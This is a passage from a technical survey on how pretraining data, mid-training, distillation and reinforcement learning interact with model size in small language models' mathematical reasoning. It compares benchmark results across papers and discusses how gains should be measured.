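| SmolLM-2 | 1.71B | 11.6 | 41.4 | 19.2 |

Identical fine-tuning cut the lead from 55 points to 5 over OLMo-2 and to 16 over SmolLM-2. In log-odds, the gap fell from about 2.5 to 0.2 for OLMo-2 and 0.7 for SmolLM-2. Most of the difference between the released models on MATH therefore came from training after pretraining. The comparison does not include AIME scores, so it does not show how much of the 15-point AIME gap came from the same source.

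The base-model scores alone would have been misleading. Before fine-tuning, OLMo-2 solved only 5.2% of the problems, less than half as many as SmolLM-2, but after fine-tuning it scored 12 points higher than SmolLM-2. A base model's MATH score partly depends on whether it has learned to write solutions in the expected form, which fine-tuning can teach quickly.

The remaining gaps still support the case for better pretraining, because MobileLLM-R1 is the smallest of the three models. The clearest evidence comes from comparing models of equal size. After the same fine-tuning, the 360M MobileLLM-R1 scored 19.2% on MATH and the 360M SmolLM-2 scored 5.2%, a gap of about 1.5 in log-odds. At 140M, however, the scores were 4.8% and 3.2%, both close to zero.

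Even these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the pretraining text. The models differ in architecture, and MobileLLM-R1's mid-training included distillation from an 8B model and used the training questions of several benchmarks, including GSM8K but not MATH.

Qwen3-0.6B, which MobileLLM-R1 matches, is also smaller, with 596 million parameters against 949 million. MobileLLM-R1 scores higher on AIME 2024 (15.5% to 11.3%), slightly lower on AIME 2025 (16.3% to 17.0%) and clearly lower on GSM8K (67.5% to 79.2%). Zhao and colleagues present this as a success for careful data selection, since their model used about an eighth as many tokens.

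The standard scaling law suggests that the extra parameters could explain the match. If both models had trained on the same kind of text, MobileLLM-R1's larger size would lower its loss by about 0.064, and its smaller number of tokens would raise it by about 0.027. Counting only the 1.8 trillion distinct tokens in its pretraining data makes that increase about 0.046, which is still smaller than the reduction from size. The comparison shows that a somewhat larger model can match a smaller one with much less training text. It is weak evidence that MobileLLM-R1's text was better than Qwen's.

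Comparisons with other models are stronger evidence for the mixture. Luo and colleagues tested many base models under one protocol. MobileLLM-R1 scored 27.2% on MATH, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is more than three times as large, scored 8.1%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama scored higher, at 57.6% to MobileLLM-R1's 48.2%. A small model trained on a large share of mathematics can beat a much larger general model at mathematics and still score lower on academic knowledge.

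### Whether noisy text hurts small models more

Zhao and colleagues argue that noise can easily overwhelm a small model's limited capacity. *Sub-Billion Reasoning Didn't Start with RL*, a blog post from the same team, makes the stronger claim that only large models can average out noise. If this is right, cleaning the text should help a 1B model more than a 100B model, and experiments on small models will overstate the value of data quality for large ones.

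As support, the post cites *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data* by Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024). They trained more than 200 models on text samples of varying quality, including synthetic text, and fitted a formula that converts the number of tokens into a number of effective tokens, depending on quality. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the models' accuracy on eight reasoning tasks. The experiment is unusual and valuable because it varied both text and model size and measured reasoning as well as loss. But the models ranged from 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so the study can show that quality matters for small models but not that it matters less for large ones.

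In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) added controlled amounts of noise to training data and included data quality as a variable in the scaling law. They found that cleaner data can replace some model size, and that moderate corruption did little harm. Their outcome measure was also loss, and the trade-off between data quality and model size does not by itself show that poor data harms small models more than large ones.

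Better support comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies large models trained for a long time on a limited supply of text. Sufficiently large models tolerated irrelevant and low-quality pages, and benefited from some that a filter would have removed. One likely reason is that a large model with a long training run soon exhausts the clean text and must repeat it, so even poor pages add something new. A small model with a short run can train entirely on good pages, and does worse if poor ones are included. If so, a large model's advantage depends on the amount of text available as well as on its ability to ignore noise.

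Some kinds of noise harm larger models more. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) reports tests that inserted meaningless tokens, drawn from a set of five, into the training text of models with 472 million to 5.2 billion parameters. At the same proportion of noise, training broke down more often in the larger models. Depth was the main cause, and widening the models had little effect. When 5% of the tokens were noise, training failed in 15% of runs for a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters. These failures concern the stability of training, and the inserted tokens are much stranger than a badly written web page, so the result limits the claim more than it refutes it.

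The evidence fits the narrower claim that large models cope better with ordinary poor web pages, at least when clean text is scarce, but not with every kind of corruption. No experiment here shows the same for mathematics scores. This uncertainty matters to developers because many test data mixtures on small models to save money. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, used models of 30 million parameters to choose the mixture for Olmo 3's 7B and 32B models. Ardalani and colleagues advise testing data strategies at or near the size of the intended model, which costs far more.

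## Experiments that change later training while size stays fixed

Repeatedly pretraining a model on different text is expensive, so a lot of the evidence about training quality comes from later stages. Researchers can start from one published base model, change a single later stage, and compare the results at the same parameter count.

### Why two 3B models respond differently to reinforcement learning

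*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reinforcement learning on MATH problems to two base models of equal size, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer and its scores rose substantially. Llama learned to state a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores barely rose, and on GSM8K they fell.

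The team suspected that the two models' pretraining text was responsible, but neither developer had disclosed enough to check. They therefore trained Llama on another 20 billion tokens of chosen text and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama gained little and still fell into repetition after training on FineMath-4plus, a collection of mathematical web pages, but it gained much more after training on the same quantity of text from another such collection, MegaMath-Web-Pro.

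The team compared base models trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mathematical text. The two models scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the one trained on more text scored higher afterwards. A base model's test score is therefore an incomplete guide to how much it can gain from later training.

Mixing in long worked solutions, in which the writer checks and revises earlier steps, also raised scores after reinforcement learning, but it made training unstable, with sudden jumps in answer length and drops in accuracy. A more detailed prompt helped, as did raising the length limit in steps from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

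The final recipe had two stages. In the first, Llama models trained at a constant learning rate on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages that a 70B model had rewritten. In the second, they trained at a falling learning rate on 20 billion tokens, and 30% of this text was questions with worked solutions. The team made versions with short solutions, long solutions and a mixture of both. The table shows the base models' scores in percent, and its second-stage columns use the mixed version. MMLU STEM tests knowledge of science and mathematics.

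| Parameters | MATH, original | MATH, first stage | MATH, second stage | MMLU STEM, original | MMLU STEM, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4.3 | 18.3 | 28.5 | 19.9 | 38.6 |
| 3B | 8.2 | 24.9 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 49.7 |
| 8B | 21.4 | 37.0 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 64.1 |

With both stages, the 1B model beat the original 8B model on MATH's competition problems but remained 16 points behind it on MMLU STEM, which depends more on knowledge. The MATH gain may overstate the improvement in general mathematical ability, because some of the worked solutions came from collections built on GSM8K and MATH problems. In the experiments, solutions from such sources helped more than those from ordinary web pages.

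After reinforcement learning on the 1B and 3B models, the 3B version trained on long solutions matched Qwen2.5-3B. This is good evidence that the original gap came from earlier training rather than from model size. Qwen is an imperfect comparison, though, because some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are meaningless.

The repaired model was still weak on hard problems. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) later applied reinforcement learning to a 3B OctoThinker model. Its score on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, rose from 23.4% to 55.8%, but its score on the harder AIME 2024 rose only from 1.1% to 3.8%.

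### Adding written thoughts to web text

A more ambitious form of mid-training teaches a model to reason about ordinary text before it sees any exercises. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to insert short passages of reasoning at suitable points in web pages and mathematical documents, then trained Llama-3-8B on the annotated text.

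The second step used reinforcement learning. The model read the start of a passage, wrote its own thoughts and continued the passage. It earned a reward if gpt-oss-120b judged the continuation close enough to the original. Finally, the team applied standard reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

They averaged the final scores on GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and two sets of competition problems:

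| Training of Llama-3-8B before the final reinforcement learning | Average score (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| 10.5 billion tokens of ordinary text | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 10.5 billion tokens of annotated text | 34.8 | 41.0 |
| The same annotated text, then reinforcement learning on passages | 38.4 | 46.1 |

Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the annotations fairly well, because the model, number of tokens and final stage were the same. The annotations more than doubled the average score.

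The result was different for Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model of about the same size. Training on ordinary text lowered its average from 0.357 to 0.280, and training on annotated text lowered it to 0.254. Reinforcement learning on passages then raised it to 0.366, slightly above the starting point. Tan and colleagues report these averages, but the five scores printed beside them average 0.590 before this training and 0.595 at the end.

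The order of the results is the same either way, but the individual scores change the interpretation. Qwen3-8B's GPQA-Diamond score rose from 38.8% to 42.5%, but its mathematics did not improve. Its MATH-500 score slipped from 74.9% to 74.6% and its GSM8K score from 90.7% to 89.1%. Tan and colleagues chose Llama-3-8B for their main experiments because it had not gone through mid-training. Most likely, Qwen3-8B had already learned in its own training most of what it could learn from the annotated text. The same change at the same size can raise a score by 26 points or not at all, depending on what the base model has already learned.

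### Reasoning and ordinary answers at five student sizes

Most distillation experiments change several features of the data at once. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) changed only whether the teacher's answers included a long chain of thought. Their teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, is a mixture-of-experts model that can answer either way. They collected both kinds of answer to the same questions and trained separate copies of the student models, Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5B to 14B parameters, on each kind.

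The table shows the results of training on 1.3 million general questions. The open-ended mathematics score is an average over GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME, and the last column gives the gain on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and common sense.

| Student size | Mathematics, ordinary answers (%) | Mathematics, reasoning answers (%) | Gain (points) | Gain on general multiple choice (points) |
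|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 4.7 | −6.1 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 19.6 | −0.2 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 15.5 | 3.6 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 21.3 | 5.2 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 21.1 | 8.1 |

On multiple-choice questions, the effect of reasoning data improved steadily with size, from a loss at 0.5B to a clear gain at 14B. In mathematics, the smallest student gained little, while the others gained 15 to 21 points. But on open-ended general tasks, such as reading comprehension, the gain was larger at 1.5B (23.5 points) than at 14B (8.1 points).

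Training on mathematics alone favoured the larger students more strongly. When the students trained on 300,000 mathematics problems, reasoning answers lowered the 0.5B student's mathematics score by 5.3 points compared with ordinary answers, but raised the 14B student's by 14.9. They also lowered scores on open-ended general tasks, by 23.6 points at 0.5B and 1.6 at 14B. A very small model apparently loses other skills when it learns long mathematical reasoning, while a larger one can keep them.

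One reason may be that the same data did not suit every student equally. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) proposes rating a reasoning dataset for a given student by its quality, its difficulty relative to that student and the student's ability. Boizard and colleagues gave all five students the same questions, which may have been too hard for the smallest. They found that wrong answers were about twice as long as right ones at 0.5B and 1.5 times as long at 14B. The small students often restated the problem or followed dead ends.

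Reasoning data had a large effect at a fixed size. The 3B student trained on it scored 55.4% in mathematics and the 14B student trained on ordinary answers scored 53.6%, so changing the answer format helped about as much as a nearly fivefold increase in size. But the reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times longer, which meant more computation in both training and use. For one calculus problem, the teacher's ordinary answer had 1,417 characters and its reasoning answer had 11,225.

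Boizard and colleagues found that, at equal computation, a larger model trained on ordinary answers usually did as well as or better than a smaller one trained on reasoning answers. In mathematics, a 7B student trained on ordinary answers matched a 1.5B student trained on reasoning answers and took 1.6 times less computation to train. Reasoning data was competitive only on open-ended tasks, mainly for students of 7B or more. Training on ordinary answers first and then on reasoning answers for the last 25% of examples gave most of the benefit of reasoning data with a fraction of the training computation.

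A developer who needs a model to fit in a phone's memory should choose the small model trained on reasoning data, but one with plenty of memory and a tight computing budget may do better with a larger model that answers briefly.

### How the teacher's size enters the data

In these experiments, "fixed size" means the size of the student. The data came from a teacher with 235B parameters, 22B of them active. The OctoThinker team used a 70B model to rewrite web pages, and Tan and colleagues used a 120B model to write thoughts and judge continuations. Strong teachers also wrote the solutions for Sina Weibo's 3B model, VibeThinker-3B.

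A teacher model's answers contain choices that the student would otherwise have to discover, such as which method to try and when to check a result. The teacher needed its parameters to make those choices, but the student only has to imitate them, and it runs without the teacher after training. The training data therefore gives the student part of the benefit of a larger model, and the developer pays to generate that data only once.

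Boizard and colleagues compared two formats from one teacher, so the teacher's size cannot explain the difference between them. But their 3B student does not show that developers can do without large models, since a model nearly 80 times its size generated its training data. Better data reduces the number of parameters needed to answer a question, but developers may still need just as large a model at some stage of producing the smaller one.

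Two comparisons cited by Boizard and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much a teacher adds. DeepSeek's distilled model had an average score of 71.55, about 13 points above the 58.45 of its model trained by reinforcement learning alone. For Mistral's 24B model, the average was 60.71 with distillation and 58.91 with reinforcement learning alone, a difference of about 2 points.

A student rarely matches its teacher's accuracy. The teacher scored 92.1% on the open-ended mathematics tests, while even the 14B student reached only 74.7% after general training and 81.3% after training on mathematics alone. A cleaner test of the teacher's effect would train identical students on data from teachers of several sizes. Boizard and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 49B teacher, but they also changed the students, so the two runs do not isolate that effect.

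### How the reward loop works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no teacher at this stage, only problems and a way to check answers. The most common method in these studies is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, choosing words at random according to its own probabilities. A program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each answer with the others in its group:

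$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Here *R*ᵢ is the reward of answer *i*, and *A*ᵢ is its advantage. Training raises the probability of each token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. A limit on the size of each change keeps one lucky answer from altering the model too much. The updated model then generates new answers, and the cycle repeats.

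Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Model size therefore affects training indirectly. If a model solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts, a group of four attempts contains at least one right answer only 8% of the time, and a group of 16 does so 28% of the time. A larger model that solves the problem in 30% of attempts gets a mixture of right and wrong answers in about three-quarters of its groups of four, so it receives far more usable feedback from the same problems.

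### When hard problems get in the way

In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) tested how small models respond to problems that are too hard for them. They first taught Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B parameters the answer format with brief supervised fine-tuning. They then trained the models with GRPO on MATH problems, using either all five difficulty levels or only Levels 1 to 3.

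| Parameters | Trained on Levels 1–3 (%) | Trained on Levels 1–5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21.5 | 18.7 |
| 1.5B | 38.4 | 36.6 |
| 3B | 46.9 | 47.0 |

Adding the hardest problems to the training data lowered the accuracy of the two smaller models and made no difference to the 3B model. The 1.5B model did worse even on the hardest problems, scoring 12.5% on Level 5 after training on all levels and 14.9% after training only on the easier ones.

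The easier set also required about 45% as many training steps, which might have explained the result. To check, Yadav and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on a random sample of all levels, the same size as the easier set. This model did even worse than the one trained on everything, which suggests that the difficulty of the problems mattered.

The differences are small. The test had at most 2,680 problems, so at the 1.5B model's accuracy, a difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points from sampling alone. That model's 1.8-point loss could be due to chance, but the 0.5B model's 2.8-point loss is less likely to be.

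Yadav and colleagues conclude that models below 3B meet a "capacity boundary" that better training cannot overcome. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because their settings made hard problems unusually difficult to learn from. The models wrote only four answers per problem, each of at most 768 tokens. On Level 5, the 0.5B model failed to give a readable answer 20.2% of the time, the 1.5B model 18.1%, and the 3B model 13.3%.

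The reward may have made this worse. A wrong answer to a Level 5 problem lost 2.3 points, while an answer that the program could not read lost 6. When all four answers were wrong, most of the difference in their rewards came from formatting, so the update could improve formatting without improving accuracy. In most runs, the team trained only small added matrices (LoRA) and left the original weights unchanged. Training all the weights of the 0.5B model gave a similar pattern, so LoRA is an unlikely cause. But VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, which rules out any general limit of this kind at 3B.

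Training on an easier dataset sometimes led to higher accuracy. On MATH problems with numerical answers, the 3B model scored 54.1% after training on GSM8K and 51.2% after training on all levels of MATH. The 1.5B model scored 44.6% and 39.0%, respectively. The GSM8K training also used three times the learning rate, two passes through the data instead of one, and partial credit for nearly correct numbers, so difficulty was only one of several differences.

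Hard problems can also help a small model. In *Learning from Less*, presented at the MLSys conference, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on sets of only 100 to 500 computer-generated problems. The problems involved counting numbers that met several conditions, answering questions about networks of linked points, or tracking objects as they moved on a grid. The researchers compared sets of easy problems, defined as those that at least two-thirds of ten other models had solved, with sets that mixed easy, medium and hard ones.

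| Type of problem | Training set | Before training (%) | After 100 problems (%) | After 200 problems (%) | After 500 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting | Mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Networks | Easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Networks | Mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Grid | Easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Grid | Mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

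In counting, 100 mixed problems worked as well as 500 easy ones. In the network problems, easy sets were better at every size, again because of answer length. Harder networks needed longer answers. In the mixed sets, 67% to 73% of the model's attempts ended without a readable answer, often because they ran out of tokens, so training had few correct attempts to reinforce.

More data did not always help. The number of training steps stayed the same, so the model practised each problem less often when there were more problems. Bauer and colleagues ran each setting once, so some results might not recur, such as the fall to 21.9% when training on 100 easy counting problems became unstable. Together with the GRPO experiment, the results suggest that difficult problems are useful when a model can occasionally finish and solve them, and wasteful or harmful when it cannot.

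### Rewarding longer reasoning

The reward can also depend on the length of an answer. Wang, Yan and colleagues note that a model has some chance of stopping after each token, so very long answers are rare and training seldom reinforces them. They gave each problem a target length, equal to the original model's answer length plus a fixed extension. Only wrong answers lost reward for falling short of the target, in proportion to the shortfall, at a rate of 0.1 for every 3,000 tokens. A separate penalty discouraged the model from repeating phrases to fill space.

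The extension had to be modest because the 4B model began repeating itself and became less accurate when the team demanded 8,000 extra tokens at once. They applied the method to Qwen3 base models of three sizes and averaged the scores on MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two other sets of competition problems.

| Parameters | Base model (%) | After standard reinforcement learning (%) | After adding the length reward (%) |
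|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 20.6 | 30.6 | 38.2 |
| 4B | 30.2 | 49.4 | 53.8 |
| 8B | 32.2 | 56.3 | 58.8 |

The length reward added 7.6 points at 1.7B, 4.4 at 4B and 2.5 at 8B. Standard reinforcement learning showed the opposite trend, with gains of 10.0, 19.2 and 24.1 points at the same sizes. The length reward helped most on hard problems at the smallest size, where the AIME 2024 score rose from 8.1% to 17.5%. The resulting models write longer answers, so some of this improvement comes from additional test-time compute.

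### Do small or large models gain more?

The answer depends partly on how one measures a gain. The simplest measure is percentage points. Another is the share of errors removed, which is the gain divided by the percentage of problems the model got wrong before. A rise from 20% to 40% removes a quarter of the errors, while a rise from 80% to 90% removes half of them. A third measure is log-odds.

In OctoThinker's results on MATH, which model gained more from mid-training depends on the measure. Both stages together added 24.2 points to the 1B model's score and 23.5 to the 8B model's, which is nearly the same. They removed 25% of the 1B model's errors and 30% of the 8B model's, so the 8B model gained more by that measure. In log-odds, the 1B model gained twice as much, 2.2 against 1.1. The 1B model also went from solving one problem in 23 to more than one in four, while the 8B model roughly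 doubled its score.

The same calculation for the other experiments gives this comparison, with the smaller model's figure first in each pair:

| Change in training | Sizes compared | Gain in points | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage mid-training, on MATH | 1B and 8B | 24.2 and 23.5 | 25% and 30% | 2.2 and 1.1 |
| Reasoning answers instead of ordinary ones, on open-ended mathematics | 1.5B and 14B | 19.6 and 21.1 | 26% and 45% | 0.9 and 0.9 |
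| Standard reinforcement learning, on five mathematics tests | 1.7B and 8B | 10.0 and 24.1 | 13% and 36% | 0.5 and 1.0 |
| Adding the length reward, on the same tests | 1.7B and 8B | 7.6 and 2.5 | 11% and 6% | 0.3 and 0.1 |

On every scale, the larger model gained more from reinforcement learning and the smaller model gained more from the length reward. For the other two changes, which model gained more depends on the scale. The share of errors removed tends to favour a model that starts with a higher score, because it divides the gain by fewer remaining errors. Log-odds give more weight to gains at scores near zero, which favours small models on hard tests.

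The share of errors removed suits readers who want to know how often a deployed model will fail. Log-odds are usually better for estimating how much training improved the model's underlying ability, but they are unreliable when the starting score is close to zero and based on only a few problems.

Log-odds also help to separate the effect of size from the effect of difficulty. In the experiment by Wang, Yan and colleagues, standard reinforcement learning raised the 8B model's log-odds by about 0.6 more than the 1.7B model's on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024. In raw scores, the larger model's advantage seems to grow with difficulty. The 1.7B and 8B models gained 19.4 and 22.0 points on MATH-500, but 4.7 and 24.1 points on AIME. That apparent effect of difficulty came from the small model's AIME scores being close to the floor.

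Larger models may gain more from reinforcement learning because they solve more of the training problems at least occasionally, and so get more feedback to learn from. Bauer and colleagues also cite an earlier study of Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B in which the larger ones learned more from the same number of examples. The trend may not continue at larger sizes on the same problems, because a model that solves nearly every problem on every attempt gets as little feedback as one that solves none. It needs harder problems to keep improving.

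## Larger and smaller models of one family on harder and harder problems

Larger models may gain more from reinforcement learning because they can already solve more of the hard problems. Researchers can measure this initial advantage directly by testing several sizes of model from one family on problems that get harder in measured steps.

Ordinary tests differ in more than difficulty. AIME is harder than MATH, but it also has far fewer problems and a different mix of topics, so a change in the gap between two models from one test to the other may have several causes. A program can instead generate problems whose difficulty depends on one number, such as the length of a list. It can produce as many as the experiment needs, and models cannot have memorised the answers.

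### Accuracy against problem length

Laber and colleagues ran this experiment on the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, whose models have 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 70B parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek made them by training smaller open models on the output of DeepSeek-R1, its 671B reasoning model.

The models worked on four tasks. In the addition task, they summed *n* whole numbers between 0 and 100. In the index task, they returned the number at a given position in a list of *n* numbers. In the parity task, they decided whether a string of *n* zeros and ones contained an even number of ones. In the brackets task, they decided whether a sequence of *n* brackets was properly nested. A simple procedure solves each task, so a model that fails on a long problem has usually made a mistake in carrying it out.

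For each task, the team generated 100 random problems at each of 12 lengths from 2 to 500. Every model answered all 4,800 problems with a chain of thought at three settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The results below are from the middle temperature, 0.6, which is the recommended setting. Answers unfinished after 75,000 tokens counted as wrong.

Accuracy in addition fell with length along an exponential curve:

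$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

Here $p_0$ is the accuracy on the shortest imaginable problem, $p_\infty$ is the floor that accuracy approaches on very long problems, and $\nu$ is the decay scale. At length $\nu$, the accuracy above the floor has fallen to 37% of its starting value, so a larger $\nu$ means that accuracy falls more slowly as problems get longer.

A model would produce this curve if it had the same small chance of an error at every number, because its chance of a perfect sum would shrink by the same factor with each extra number. $\nu$ would then be roughly how many numbers the model adds per error. Laber and colleagues fitted the curve but did not test this explanation, which would be more complicated for a model that checks its own work.

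For addition, $\nu$ rose from 26 in the 1.5B model to 363 in the 70B model, roughly as a power of the parameter count *N*:

$$\nu \propto N^{0.69}$$

The 95% credible interval for the exponent runs from 0.53 to 0.85. Doubling the size multiplies $\nu$ by $2^{0.69}$, or about 1.61. A model needs about 2.7 times as many parameters to add a list twice as long with the same accuracy, and about 28 times as many for a list ten times as long.

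The team suggests two reasons why $\nu$ grows more slowly than size. A model's width and depth grow more slowly than its parameter count, and they may determine how much of a long problem it can combine. Long problems may also draw on several abilities, and the one that improves most slowly would limit overall performance.

### A gap that widens and then shrinks

The fitted values for the smallest and largest models, 26.4 and 363.5, show how the gap between them changes with difficulty. For simplicity, suppose both start at 100% and have a floor of zero.

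| Numbers to add | 1.5B model (%) | 70B model (%) | Gap (points) | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68 | 97 | 29 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 15 | 87 | 72 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2 | 76 | 74 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 58 | 58 | 7.9 |
| 500 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 17.9 |

The accuracy gap between the small and large models peaks at about 76 points, for sums of 75 numbers. On shorter sums the small model still gets many right, and on longer ones the large model starts to fail too. An evaluator who tested only sums of 10 numbers, or only sums of 500, would find a gap of 25 to 29 points and might greatly underestimate the effect of a 47-fold difference in size.

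The gap in log-odds grows at every step, so the larger model's advantage increases with difficulty. The gap in points alone would not show this, because it would widen and then shrink even if the lead in log-odds were constant. An experiment of this size cannot measure the increase on the hardest problems, because the curve predicts that the 1.5B model gets one sum of 500 numbers right in about 170 million attempts, and a set of 100 problems cannot distinguish that rate from one in a thousand. Near-zero accuracy also limits training, since Yadav and colleagues found that the hardest MATH problems added little for their smaller models.

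The benefit of extra size also depends on the length of the sum. Under the fitted law, a 140B model would have a $\nu$ of about 586. Going from 70B to 140B would raise accuracy from 97% to 98% on sums of 10 numbers, from 76% to 84% on sums of 100, and from 25% to 43% on sums of 500. These figures extrapolate beyond the largest model in the experiment, but they illustrate why a developer whose users ask easy questions may gain almost nothing from a larger model.

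### Weaker laws for the other tasks

The exponent of 0.69 is for addition. Laber and colleagues fitted every task twice, once with a single floor for all five models and once with a separate floor for each. To choose between the two versions, they removed one combination of model size and problem length at a time, refitted the curves and checked how well each version predicted the missing result. The table gives the decay scales from the version that predicted better.

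| Task | Floor | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 70B | Exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Shared | 26 | 67 | 131 | 212 | 363 | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.85) |
| Index | Shared | 75 | 202 | 615 | 287 | 679 | 0.52 (0.19 to 0.86) |
| Parity | Separate | 25 | 81 | 57 | 42 | 103 | 0.25 (−0.07 to 0.57) |
| Brackets | Separate | 27 | 42 | 39 | 45 | 34 | 0.07 (−0.17 to 0.30) |

For brackets, the conclusion depends on the choice of floor. With a shared floor, the exponent is 0.69, the same as for addition. With separate floors, it is close to zero, so accuracy fell about as quickly in large models as in small ones. Guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no task, and on long sequences the larger models settled near that figure, while the smaller ones settled near zero because they often gave no answer. The larger models were therefore more likely to finish with an answer, and a shared floor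 makes them look better at handling longer sequences.

The index task has a different irregularity. The 14B model's decay scale is more than twice that of the 32B model, although both have the same developer and teacher. Single sizes can deviate widely from a steady trend across a family, so comparing two neighbouring sizes may suggest the wrong direction for the trend.

The models in the family also differ in more than size. DeepSeek built four of them on Qwen models and the 70B one on a Llama model, so going from 32B to 70B also changes the pretraining text and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), a weakness that the team acknowledges. This seems to matter little for addition, because a straight-line fit on logarithmic scales to the four Qwen-based models alone also gives an exponent of about 0.69. It matters more for parity, where the Llama-based model has the highest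 decay scale and the Qwen-based ones show no steady rise after 7B.

The length of correct answers did not follow model size in any of the four tasks. For addition with about 118 numbers, the fitted length was roughly 3,400 tokens for the 7B model, 11,700 for the 14B, 4,500 for the 32B and 9,000 for the 70B. The 32B model was much more accurate than the 14B model and wrote less than half as much, so extra test-time compute from longer chains of thought does not explain its lead. Length did grow with problem size, but more slowly. In the index task, for example, doubling the list made correct answers 43% to 48% longer.

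### What larger models do differently

Adding a long list of numbers tests whether a model can carry out many steps without an error, but not whether it can choose a method. *Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026) studied larger models' advantage in choosing a method by comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with GPT-OSS-120B, with ten runs per model on each question.

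The larger model led by 6.4 points on average in the Qwen pair (65.8% against 59.4%) and by 7.4 points in the GPT-OSS pair (66.9% against 59.5%). These averages weight mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming equally. The scores below are percentages from some of the individual tests. JEEBench takes its questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and Omni-MATH and OlympiadBench contain olympiad-level problems.

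| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEEBench, mathematics | 92.8 | 95.6 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| HMMT | 55.7 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 85.3 |
| Omni-MATH | 44.6 | 49.7 | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| GPQA, physics | 59.1 | 69.1 | 91.6 | 94.5 |
| GPQA, chemistry | 59.1 | 68.0 | 43.7 | 65.9 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 26.4 | 31.3 | 29.6 | 29.3 |

The three mathematics tests can be roughly ordered by difficulty, with JEEBench the easiest and Omni-MATH the hardest. In the Qwen pair, the lead in points grows slightly with difficulty, from 2.9 to 4.3 to 5.1, but the lead in log-odds falls from 0.5 to about 0.2. In the GPT-OSS pair, the lead in log-odds rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and then drops to 0.5. Neither pair shows the steady growth seen in addition. The mathematics tests also differ in subject and answer format, and the models in each pair differ in size only fourfold or sixfold,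 compared with a 47-fold range in the addition experiment.

The larger model's average lead is also spread unevenly across questions. Lin and Huang kept only the questions on which the larger model's success rate over ten runs was at least 60 percentage points higher. Of 2,919 questions, this left 115 for Qwen and 106 for GPT-OSS, about 4% each. Chance can explain only a few of these. If two models were equally likely to answer a question correctly, one would lead the other by six or more runs out of ten at most 0.6% of the time, or on at most about 17 of the 2,919 questions.

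These few questions account for much of the larger model's lead. For Qwen, 51 of the 1,600 programming questions passed the filter, and the larger model led by at least 60 points on each. Together they add at least 1.9 points to its average lead across all the programming questions, which was 3.3 points. On most of the others, the two models did about equally well, or their small differences nearly cancelled out.

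To find out what the larger models did better on the retained questions, Lin and Huang gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro pairs of transcripts, one from the larger model and one from the smaller. For each pair, Gemini listed two to five advantages of the larger model, each in at most ten words. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 1,824 descriptions for Qwen and 1,963 for GPT-OSS. They converted these into numerical vectors that place similar meanings close together, then sorted each set into six clusters. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 named the clusters and helped choose among several groupings.

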